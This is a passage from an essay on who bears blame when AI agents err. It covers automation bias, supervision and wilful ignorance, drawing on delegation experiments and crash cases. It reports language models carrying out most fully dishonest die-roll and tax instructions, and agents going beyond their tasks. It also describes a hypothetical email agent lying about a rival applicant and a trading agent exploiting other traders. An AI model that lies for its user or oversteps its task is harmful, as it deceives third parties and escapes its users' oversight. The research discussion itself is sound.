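If people check better when they expect to answer for their mistakes, a lapse looks more like a lack of effort. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether they do in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots in a flight simulator, making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, did make fewer errors. Pilots already risk their licence, job and life if they make mistakes at work, so an experimenter's instruction may add very little.

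Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) attributes the bias to how people direct their limited attention, which tends to go where they expect to need it. When a machine is nearly always right, people attend to other tasks instead, especially when several compete for their attention. They can even look at the evidence of a failure and not take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice does not cure it and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Training can still reduce it, since Skitka's teaching cut errors of commission by about a third.

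On this account, the lapse is partly a side effect of sensibly limiting attention, since nobody could get through a day while attending equally to everything that might go wrong. The account also explains why good intentions offer little protection. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study in which respondents overall said they accepted responsibility, but those who trusted a self-driving system more were less likely to stay aware enough to take over.

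### Checking agents and language models

Much of the early research on automation bias used cockpit simulators. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people who could program in Python each supervise a coding agent through six tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had said beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions.

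Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but people who often used AI agents did no better than people who seldom did.

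An obvious failure made participants more alert, though apparently not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. These numbers are small.

Users of agents often supervise by answering requests for permission. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry oversee a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40 per cent of the time. They did distinguish between actions, since 88 per cent allowed a call to the airport but only 21 per cent allowed a public post that the user was travelling. They spent an average of about eight seconds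 on each decision.

Other participants could write rules in advance that told the assistant to always allow a type of action, never allow it, or ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some participants probably wanted the actions they approved, since a traveller may be glad of the $12 insurance the assistant offered to buy. Most of the actions put only the user's own money, files or privacy at risk. The study shows how readily people let an agent exceed its task, but it doesn't show how they would treat a message that could make a stranger lose a flat.

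Users face many more prompts outside the laboratory. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue, in which people grow used to prompts and stop reading them, as a core weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do.

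The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with suggestions from an AI. They corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Some of the evidence is less bleak. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with an AI's advice, and wrong advice led them to give up a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases in which the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with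 no stake in the answer. Perhaps some people who seem unable to check an AI's advice just have no reason to.

A private user has much more reason to check for what might hurt them than for what might hurt a rival. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that an agent be overseen by someone who does not benefit when its output is approved. A company can assign such a person, but the man in the rental case would have had to ask someone like a friend to read his mail.

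### Whether the lapse is excused

The excuse can be stated as a short argument:

- People deserve blame for a lapse of attention only if a normal person in their position could have avoided it.
- A normal person cannot keep watching closely for long over a machine that is nearly always right.
- Therefore a supervisor who misses a rare failure of such a machine does not deserve blame for the lapse.

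Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubt that many people could stay alert enough to supervise a driverless car. German cars had on average one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres. If driverless cars do better, the person inside must watch, with nothing else to do, for an event that may come once in two million kilometres. If people typically cannot intervene in time, they argue, it is a kind of defamation for the state to declare that someone's inattention killed a person. They would accept a duty to watch as long as it reduces accidents, but only for dangers that a driver could reasonably be expected to see coming.

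This is convincing about long journeys in very safe cars, but much weaker elsewhere, because "cannot" is made to include things people could do but often don't. Most drivers sometimes break the speed limit, and nobody concludes that they are unable to slow down. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants missed most silent defects, but those who found them had mainly spent longer on the task, which the others could also have done. Normal people fail when they have to watch continuously with almost nothing to see. The man in the rental case only needed to read a few emails, one at a time, whenever he liked. Henry Brown's task in the money case would have been somewhere in between, since he might have had to follow a system for hours through steps he only half understood.

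People who know about a weakness can also plan for it. A driver who knows he gets drowsy after midnight can stop for the night, and if he drives on and falls asleep, being unconscious doesn't excuse him. This is another case of tracing responsibility for a lapse back to an earlier choice. Similarly, a user who knows that the fiftieth prompt will get less attention than the first can set the agent to ask only about messages to strangers, or read the drafts in short batches.

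Knowing that checks fail may also make it wrong to delegate at all. Ben could delegate to his risky agent only because an hour's checking would prevent nine-tenths of its £400 of expected harm. Suppose instead that he catches only 28 in 71 of the harms, as Dissanayake's participants did. Checking is still worth the hour, because it prevents about £158 of expected harm, but it leaves £242. He should therefore write the emails himself, which would remove all of that harm at an extra cost of £60. The rate comes from programming and may not carry over to emails, but the less harm checking prevents, the weaker the case for delegating. Ben cannot say both that he delegated responsibly because he would check and that nobody could expect his checking to work.

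This reply depends on what he knew. Dissanayake's participants were confident when they were wrong, and a user who has never heard of automation bias may sincerely believe that a quick look is enough. Training therefore affects blame both by making people somewhat better at resisting wrong instructions, as Skitka found, and by removing the excuse of ignorance. Employers ought to train anyone who works with a machine all day. Private users seldom get any training, and an instruction in the terms of service to review all output is a poor substitute.

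It also matters whether the person agreed to watch. A lifeguard who misses a drowning swimmer may have done no worse than a sunbather who also failed to notice, but the lifeguard took the job, so nobody else was watching. Other people rely on a supervisor in the same way. Still, agreeing to a task does not make it possible. If a lifeguard agrees to watch ten miles of beach alone, the fault lies in the agreement, and mostly with whoever proposed it. A supervisor can fairly promise only to try, which for a driver means staying awake, looking at the road and putting the phone away. Supervisors who keep that promise and still miss the failure are excused, but those who were hardly trying are not.

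### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the force and protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, blaming the human protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

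One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the crew mishandled the aircraft. Much of the public blame went to the pilots. They made serious errors, but years of automated flying had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over without warning when their speed readings were unreliable.

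In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita look for the causes of the bias in users, technical design and organisations. Of these, only the user is likely to be present when something goes wrong. A product that sends users hundreds of unreadable prompts and then treats each click as informed consent is likely to turn them into moral crumple zones.

But not every human who gets blamed is a moral crumple zone. Elish's operators were mostly employees, who did not design the system and could not easily refuse to use it. The man with the email agent picked the software, set the task and could have stopped at any time. Even a person who is a crumple zone may be partly at fault, as the pilots' errors show. The complaint is that the nearest person takes blame that belongs to others, or more than their conduct deserves, and they may still deserve some.

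### Choices that could not have changed the outcome

Designers sometimes narrow an overseer's options to make mistakes less likely. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the overseer's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies and had seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had greyed out two, four or five of them as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action. The last emergency always ended in a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one.

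Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with more options, and felt that they had done less to cause it and knew less about it. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six actions, so one alternative was enough to maintain the sense of responsibility. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the developer was. Over the first nine emergencies, those with one action made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available.

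Faas and colleagues warn designers against pseudo-choices, options that look like a decision but give the overseer no real way to affect the result. Participants who had only one action to select could reject it, but this would not have saved the drone, and hardly any did. Following earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others, Faas and colleagues argue that oversight built on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible, and should not satisfy laws that require a human overseer.

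In the last emergency, participants with six actions had no more power to save the drone than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. They could not have known that every action would fail, so the feeling was understandable. But it depended on how much choice they appeared to have rather than how much they had. Faas and colleagues do not press the point, but whether a user feels guilty after clicking "approve" is therefore weak evidence of whether the user is to blame.

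Whether an approval prompt is a pseudo-choice depends on what refusing would do and what the user can tell from the screen. If the man in the rental case had seen the full text of the email, he would have had a real choice, because refusing would have kept it from the landlord. If the prompt had read only "Allow the agent to use email?", he could still have refused, but he could not have told this message from a harmless one. Any blame would then have to rest on his use of an agent with such uninformative prompts.

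### Two supervisors in court

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as a paid safety operator. According to preliminary findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board, quoted in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020), the system determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that the car needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to step in, but had not designed the system to alert her.

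Vasquez had been looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. In its final report in 2019, the Board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Without those facts, she would look like a perfect crumple zone, since 1.3 seconds without a warning is too little time to react. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone, so a second operator might not have spotted Herzberg any sooner, but might well have discouraged Vasquez from using her phone.

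Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez, the operator, with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of probation. The normal limits of human attention do not excuse her, because she was not trying to stay alert. Those limits do count against Uber, which could have predicted that some operators would stop paying attention and still let a pedestrian's life depend on their alertness.

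*Benavides v. Tesla* had a different outcome. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. He told the court he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

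In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Participants in experiments on such crashes also tend to blame the driver more than the car. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial, and Judge Beth Bloom refused in early 2026.

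The contrast arises partly because one case was criminal and the other civil. Arizona's prosecutors had to decide whom they could convict of a crime, and they found one person. The Florida jury could divide fault, and it did not let McGee's carelessness excuse a company whose product made that carelessness easier. The divided verdict better describes what went wrong, because in both crashes a person stopped looking and a company had given that person less and less reason to look. However, its percentages divide the compensation and do not measure how bad a person McGee was.

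Vasquez was paid to watch the road and McGee was still the driver, but the woman in the taxi had not agreed to watch anything. British law already gives a person behind the wheel immunity from many driving offences while an authorised car drives itself. The man in the rental case is harder to place. Nobody hired him to supervise his agent, and he may never have thought of himself as its supervisor, but nobody else was watching it.

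## Vague instructions and wilful ignorance

The man in the rental case may have left his sent mail unread because he was busy or because he trusted the agent. He may also have preferred not to know what was in it. Suppose he told the agent only to get the flat because he thought that, without further instructions, it might tell a landlord things he would be ashamed to say himself. He has not ordered a lie, and might refuse to if the agent asked him outright, but he hopes to benefit from one.

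People practised wilful ignorance long before there were AI agents. *Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) describes criminal defence lawyers who rarely ask a client "Did you do it?" They ask what evidence the police have, and cut the client off if he starts to say too much, so that they can later deny having known. A sales director who sets an impossible target and doesn't want to hear how the team meets it does something similar.

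### When ignorance is wilful

Wilful ignorance means deliberately avoiding knowledge of a wrong one suspects, so that one can deny knowing about it. American courts developed the idea in cases like *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A man said that a stranger had paid him $100 to drive a car into the country, and that he did not know about the 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment. The law punished only those who knowingly brought in drugs, but the court upheld his conviction, reasoning that a driver who deliberately avoids finding out can count as knowing.

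Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), set four conditions for wilful ignorance. The person suspects wrongdoing, has good reason to suspect it, does not use quick and ordinary means of finding out, and stays ignorant to escape blame or liability if caught.

The first condition separates wilful from innocent ignorance. Husak and Callender discuss a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico, which he carries home without looking inside. The child has chosen not to know what the package contains, but he suspects nothing, so he is innocent even if it holds drugs. The last condition separates wilful ignorance from ordinary recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. A courier who suspects drugs but is too lazy to open the case is reckless. He is wilfully ignorant if he leaves it shut so that he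 can say he never looked.

Trust is harder to tell apart from wilful ignorance, because a trusting user and a wilfully ignorant one may both leave every message unread. One test is whether they would refuse information that took no effort to get. Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a car company who suspects that his managers are faking emissions tests. His advisers offer to investigate, and he tells them not to bother and never to mention it again. A user who simply trusted his agent would have no reason to turn down a summary of what it had written about other applicants.

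The suspicion need not be strong. In another of Husak and Callender's examples, a stranger pays two tourists to carry a suitcase each and assures them that one of the cases is empty. Each thinks it no more likely than not that his case contains drugs. With three tourists and two empty cases, each can think that his own is probably empty. Husak and Callender would still call them all wilfully ignorant. By the same reasoning, a user can be wilfully ignorant of a lie he thinks the agent probably won't tell.

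Sarch drops the condition about motive and requires only that a person seriously suspects something and deliberately fails to take reasonable steps to find out more. This makes less difference for private users than it might seem, because few expect to be prosecuted but many would like to be able to tell their friends, or themselves, that they had no idea. Some philosophers drop the suspicion requirement too. Sarch considers a host who should realise that the salad dressing may contain seafood, but whose dislike of an allergic guest stops the host from thinking of it. He classes this as a kind of negligence, which seems right. A user's wish for a flat could easily keep the possibility of a lie from occurring to him, but he is then not avoiding anything he suspects.

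A user who gives an agent a vague instruction has less excuse, in one respect, than a courier who doesn't look inside a suitcase of drugs. The drugs are already in the suitcase, but the agent has not yet lied when the user writes the instruction, so the user can forbid the lie as well as find out about it.

### Whether it is as bad as knowing

Courts treat wilfully ignorant people as if they knew the incriminating fact, and justify this by the equal culpability thesis. Sarch's version holds that someone who commits an offence while wilfully ignorant of an incriminating fact is at least as culpable as an otherwise identical person who commits the same offence knowing it.

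The man in the rental case is therefore best compared to a man who knew that his agent would lie and let it, rather than one who ordered the lie to ruin his rival's chances. Sarch argues that no kind of culpable ignorance is enough by itself to make someone as culpable as a person who acts on purpose.

The legal scholars Rollin Perkins and Ronald Boyce support the thesis by arguing that no honest person would avoid the truth for fear of learning that their plan was illegal. Husak and Callender reply that this shows that wilfully ignorant people are culpable, but not how culpable they are, since dishonest people are not all equally bad. A more practical argument is that people would arrange to be ignorant if ignorance always excused them. That gives courts a good reason to refuse the excuse, but it does little to establish what any one person deserves.

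The main difficulty in treating wilful ignorance as equal to knowledge is that people are usually more to blame the surer they are that they are doing harm. Someone who sees a one-in-three chance of a lie is less sure than someone who knows, so they must be at fault in some other way to be equally to blame. Sarch argues that the wilfully ignorant also fail in a duty to investigate. Ferzan, reviewing Sarch's book in *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant*, describes the result as two kinds of culpability that together equal that of knowledge.

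Wilful ignorance is not always as culpable as knowledge. *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (Sarch, 2017) describes Patty, who transports a crate for her son and decides not to check it for anything illegal because checking would damage their relationship. Perhaps she should have looked, but she seems less culpable than a mother who knew what was in the crate. *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (Hellman, 2009) goes further and argues that chosen ignorance is culpable only when the choice to stay ignorant is unjustified. A lawyer may have good professional reasons not to press a client, but it is hard to think of a comparable reason for not telling an email agent to be truthful.

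Luban distinguishes among the wilfully ignorant by their intentions. A "fox" means to do wrong and avoids knowledge only to prepare a defence, and Luban considers him as culpable as any other deliberate wrongdoer. For people who merely avoid finding out, he asks what they would have done had they known. By this test, a user in the rental case who would have stopped the email would be less culpable than one who would have let it be sent. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, whom Sarch cites, objects to relying on what people would have done. He describes a woman driving within the speed limit who is so callous that she would keep driving even if she thought it far more dangerous. Her callousness is a character flaw, but she is not driving recklessly. Simons's objection is sound for people who, like his driver, take no unreasonable risk, but a wilfully ignorant user is already taking one.

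Husak and Callender are the most sceptical that wilfully ignorant people are as culpable as those who know. They expect some to be equally culpable, others less so and a few more so. They argue that even if all were equally culpable, convicting people of knowing something they did not know would violate the rule that courts may punish only what a statute forbids. Their main reason for leniency is that the wilfully ignorant are nearly always minor figures, such as couriers. They find it "barely possible to imagine" how the organisers of a drug operation could be wilfully ignorant.

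This is quite easy to imagine with an AI agent. The man in the rental case set the goal, chose the agent and got the flat, yet he could still avoid learning how the agent secured it. He is much more like the organiser than the courier, so the argument for leniency towards minor figures does not apply to him.

### Three instructions for the rental case

Suppose first that the man writes "get the flat", as most people would. He was wilfully ignorant if he suspected that the agent might lie and kept the instruction short so that he could later say he had never told it to. If lying never occurred to him, he may have been negligent, but he was not wilfully ignorant. The instruction is the same in both cases, so its wording alone cannot show whether he was wilfully ignorant.

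"Get the flat whatever it takes" sounds worse but is often only a figure of speech. A human letting agent would probably understand it to mean viewing at seven in the morning or offering more rent, though a program might take it more literally. If the man means it literally, he has accepted lying as a means. He is like a creditor who tells a debt collector to use force if necessary. The creditor doesn't know whether the collector will hit anyone, but he has authorised it, and that explains why he is to blame without a theory of wilful ignorance.

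A man who tells his agent to "get the flat honestly", and means it, has taken the most obvious precaution against lying. If the agent lies anyway, he deserves much less blame and possibly none. But he could also add "honestly" just to have something to show people later. If he then notices an email in his sent folder with his rival's name in the subject line and decides not to open it, he is wilfully ignorant from that moment, however good his instruction was.

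The third instruction is only one word longer than the first. A man who suspects a lie and leaves that word out has no reason like Patty's for doing so, and he benefits from the result. He is nearly as blameworthy as a man who knew, but less so if he thought a lie very unlikely or would have written to the landlord as soon as he found out.

### Die rolls and dials

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people take advantage of vague ways of instructing a machine. The experiments began with a standard test of honesty, in which participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the results, earning from one cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. Everybody saw the same rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned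 60.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program in one of three ways:

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose example reports that were accurate, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
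| High-level goal | Set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants who wrote rules had to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever it saw a one, while those with the dial could cheat without mentioning any number. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that the vaguer methods would produce more cheating because they make it easier to deny one's intentions. They had not expected honesty to fall from 95 to 75 per cent with explicit rules, which suggests that delegation made some people less honest even when it did not make their intentions easier to deny.

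In a second study of 801 people, those offered a machine could decline it. Among those who used it, the results were almost the same as in the first study. About half used the machine whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected more people to use it when the method was vaguer. So participants do not seem to have delegated in order to have an excuse for cheating, but many cheated once they had one.

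The figure for the dial should be read with care because only the extreme setting counted as honest, so a participant who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial. Participants may also have seen the "maximize profit" setting as permission, since the experimenters put it there, while people who reported their own rolls had no such setting.

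### Hints to people and to machines

In the third study, 390 people gave written instructions, as users of AI agents do, instead of turning a dial. Each person wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a language model, then stated which number they had wanted the agent to report for each roll. By their own account, a quarter of the instructions were dishonest, about the same as with explicit rules and far fewer than with the dial. There was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans.

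Some participants hinted that they wanted the agent to cheat. One, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Outside readers judged 40 per cent of the instructions to be dishonest. They disagreed with the writers mostly about partial cheating, which the readers saw in 25 per cent of the instructions and the writers admitted to in 10 per cent. The writers may have hinted at more than they would admit, or the readers may have mistaken clumsy wording for a hint.

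The fourth study used a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9 per cent of it and a human agent 85.0 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but small.

The agents themselves differed much more. Köbis and colleagues paid people to act as agents, with a bonus for reporting what the writer wanted. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* gives the rates for fully dishonest instructions:

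| Task | Human agents complied | GPT-4 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Humans and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. In a further test with die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each followed 98 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, and Llama 3.3 followed 79 per cent.

A human assistant who is given a hint may well refuse to act on it, and half-hearted cheats may even count on that. These models were much less likely to refuse. A user who knows this has more reason to expect the hint to lead to a lie, and so is more reckless in giving it.

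Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little for any model except GPT-4, the oldest. A flat prohibition on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. They find this discouraging, because a developer cannot write a separate prohibition for every task and a user who wants to cheat will not write one. But it is rather good news for honest users. The man in the rental case, for example, could have written "do not say anything false about other applicants" in a few seconds.

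These models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on newer ones. Related findings are mixed. *Think Before You Lie* (2026), which mainly analyses Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, found that models were more honest in moral dilemmas when they reasoned before answering. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that most of the models it tested showed deceptive tendencies even on harmless prompts, and that these tendencies increased as the tasks became harder. Neither result shows how often current agents carry out a user's dishonest orders.

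### Delegating to other people

Economists had already studied both wilful ignorance and delegation between humans. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) had players choose between two payments to themselves, with the effect on another player hidden. Players could reveal the effect at no cost by clicking a button. Many did not click and took the larger payment. Selfish choices were more common than when players saw the effect from the start, even though no delegate was involved.

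John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010) let players hire someone else to divide money between them and a recipient. The players tended to pick agents who gave little away, so they didn't have to order anyone to be mean. Recipients got less than when players divided the money themselves. Köbis and colleagues found something similar when they showed participants how various agents had reported die rolls in the past. Participants preferred the dishonest ones, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A user can therefore give an innocent instruction and still get a selfish or dishonest result by choosing an agent likely to produce one.

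In an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012), a player could divide money unfairly or delegate the decision to another player, and those who lost out could pay to punish either of them. When the delegate chose the unfair division, they mostly punished the delegate rather than the player who had delegated. But the delegate was a person who could lose money, and software is a poor target for that kind of punishment.

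In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to share with a recipient. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35 per cent did so, although it made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less than the others. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a control condition in which an ordinary computer program did the same job, to separate the effect of seeing the AI as responsible from the effect of the procedure.

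People who chose the AI may have been planning to give less anyway. But participants with more concern for others were more likely to choose it, which makes it harder to attribute the smaller gifts to selfish people picking the AI. Those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to involve it, perhaps to feel better about keeping the money.

### Asking for worse and feeling less to blame

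Köbis and colleagues give good evidence that delegation leads people to ask for worse conduct than they would engage in themselves, since they assigned people to the methods at random and the differences were large. But they found little sign that people ask worse things of a machine than of a human delegate.

People do not always behave worse when they delegate than when they act in person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating made people more prosocial in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough between them. Delegation may do less harm when people choose a policy in advance and their own money depends on cooperating.

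The second claim is that delegation makes people feel or look less to blame. Bartling and Fischbacher's results suggest that people do look less to blame, at least when they delegate to humans. Tontrup and Sprigman's results suggest that some people also feel less responsible when an AI is involved. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, but could not clearly interpret the answers. Deniability is therefore a plausible explanation of why people cheated so much with the dial, but the study did not establish it. Some participants may instead have thought less about lying when no false number was in front of them.

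Neither claim makes the delegator less blameworthy. If the man in the rental case uses an agent because he would feel too guilty to lie in person, his guilt shows that he understands what is wrong with the lie.

### Users who did not want the harm

All the participants in the die-roll studies knew what counted as cheating and that they would be paid for it. Köbis and colleagues measured how much dishonesty participants asked for, and those who asked for honesty nearly always got it, so the experiments include no real equivalent of a user who wanted an honest result and got a lie.

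They also cannot show how many users who give vague instructions are hoping for something improper. Dishonest users may be more likely to give vague instructions, but most of the users who give them may still be honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 flat-hunters would welcome a lie and 900 would not. If 80 of the first group write a vague instruction to avoid blame, and 540 of the second write one because it is quicker, 80 of the 620 vague instructions, about 13 per cent, come from people who would welcome the lie.

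*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous paper, describes an investor who seems to be honestly unaware that her trading agent is doing wrong. The agent has learned from three years of her transactions, and in a tighter market it starts to exploit less informed traders. She may see the trades, but she approves them because they look like her usual strategy. The paper's hypothesis is that the better an agent imitates its user, the less likely the user is to notice when it does something wrong. The delegation experiments did not test this, because they did not vary how closely an agent was modelled on its user. If the hypothesis is right, the investor is not wilfully ignorant, since she never suspected anything, but she may still have been negligent.

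Köbis and colleagues mention a real product, a tool for writing customer reviews, that turned vague guidance into specific false claims and got its maker into trouble. A user who asked it for a good review of a kettle may have wanted only better prose. But the draft contained the false claims, and a user who read them and posted the review anyway could no longer plead ignorance.

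## Wanting a machine that favours its user

Participants who used a machine to cheat in the die-roll experiments knew they were asking for something dishonest. Other users want something that seems more innocent, a machine that puts them first when someone has to lose. People don't buy driverless cars to hurt pedestrians, but many buyers would like to know that the car would protect them over pedestrians in an emergency. Psychologists have mostly studied this wish by asking people to imagine themselves inside such a car or in front of it.

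### Approving of one car and buying another

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, report six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

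Participants were less keen to own a car that minimised casualties. In the third survey, of 259 people, those who imagined riding with a relative rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. On a scale up to 100, the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at any cost and 19 for one that minimised casualties. Some of this reluctance probably came from concern for the relative. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

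Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone would like other people's cars to minimise casualties but is tempted to buy one that protects its own passengers. A law could remove the temptation, but participants disliked the idea. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. A law that put people off driverless cars could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented.

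These 2015 ratings were for an imaginary purchase, and a median of 50 does not suggest strong demand for the self-protective car. According to *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, there is still not enough evidence that people would buy "egoistic" cars. Mercedes-Benz drew heavy criticism when it said its driverless cars would put their passengers first.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, suspected that the gap between approving of such cars and buying them arose because the scenarios cast participants only as passengers. They ran three experiments with 300 people each. In the first, participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve, killing its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and one that would stay on course. Those who read that they were the passenger gave the swerving car about £10,000 less than the other car. Those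 who read that they could be either the passenger or a pedestrian gave it about £30,000 more. A repeat produced similar results, and in the third experiment people who saw both perspectives were also more willing to ride in the swerving car.

Martin and colleagues say their participants were impartial because they had even odds of being a passenger or a pedestrian. But the scenario gave no odds, and ten of the eleven people in it were pedestrians. Anyone who assumed an equal chance of being each person would choose the swerving car out of self-interest, since it would cut their chance of dying from ten in eleven to one in eleven. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants chose that car out of fairness or self-interest. Martin and colleagues point out that buyers are pedestrians too, but buyers seldom walk in front of their own cars. Remembering that they are also pedestrians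 gives them a selfish reason to want other people's cars to spare pedestrians, which Bonnefon's participants already wanted.

### Inside the car and in front of it

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues asked people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the first of their seven studies, an autonomous car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. Among the 609 people analysed, 32 per cent of "passengers" chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23 per cent of "pedestrians" and 31 per cent of observers. People tended to favour their own side, but most of those who imagined being the passenger still chose to sacrifice themselves.

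Time pressure made a bigger difference. Among participants told to answer within five seconds, 22 per cent chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 37 per cent of those who had thirty seconds. Frank and colleagues think that people who answer quickly follow a simple rule against harming anyone in the road, while those who answer more slowly weigh the two lives more equally. However, the researchers left out 198 people who had answered too slowly for the first group or too quickly for the second, so the groups were no longer strictly random.

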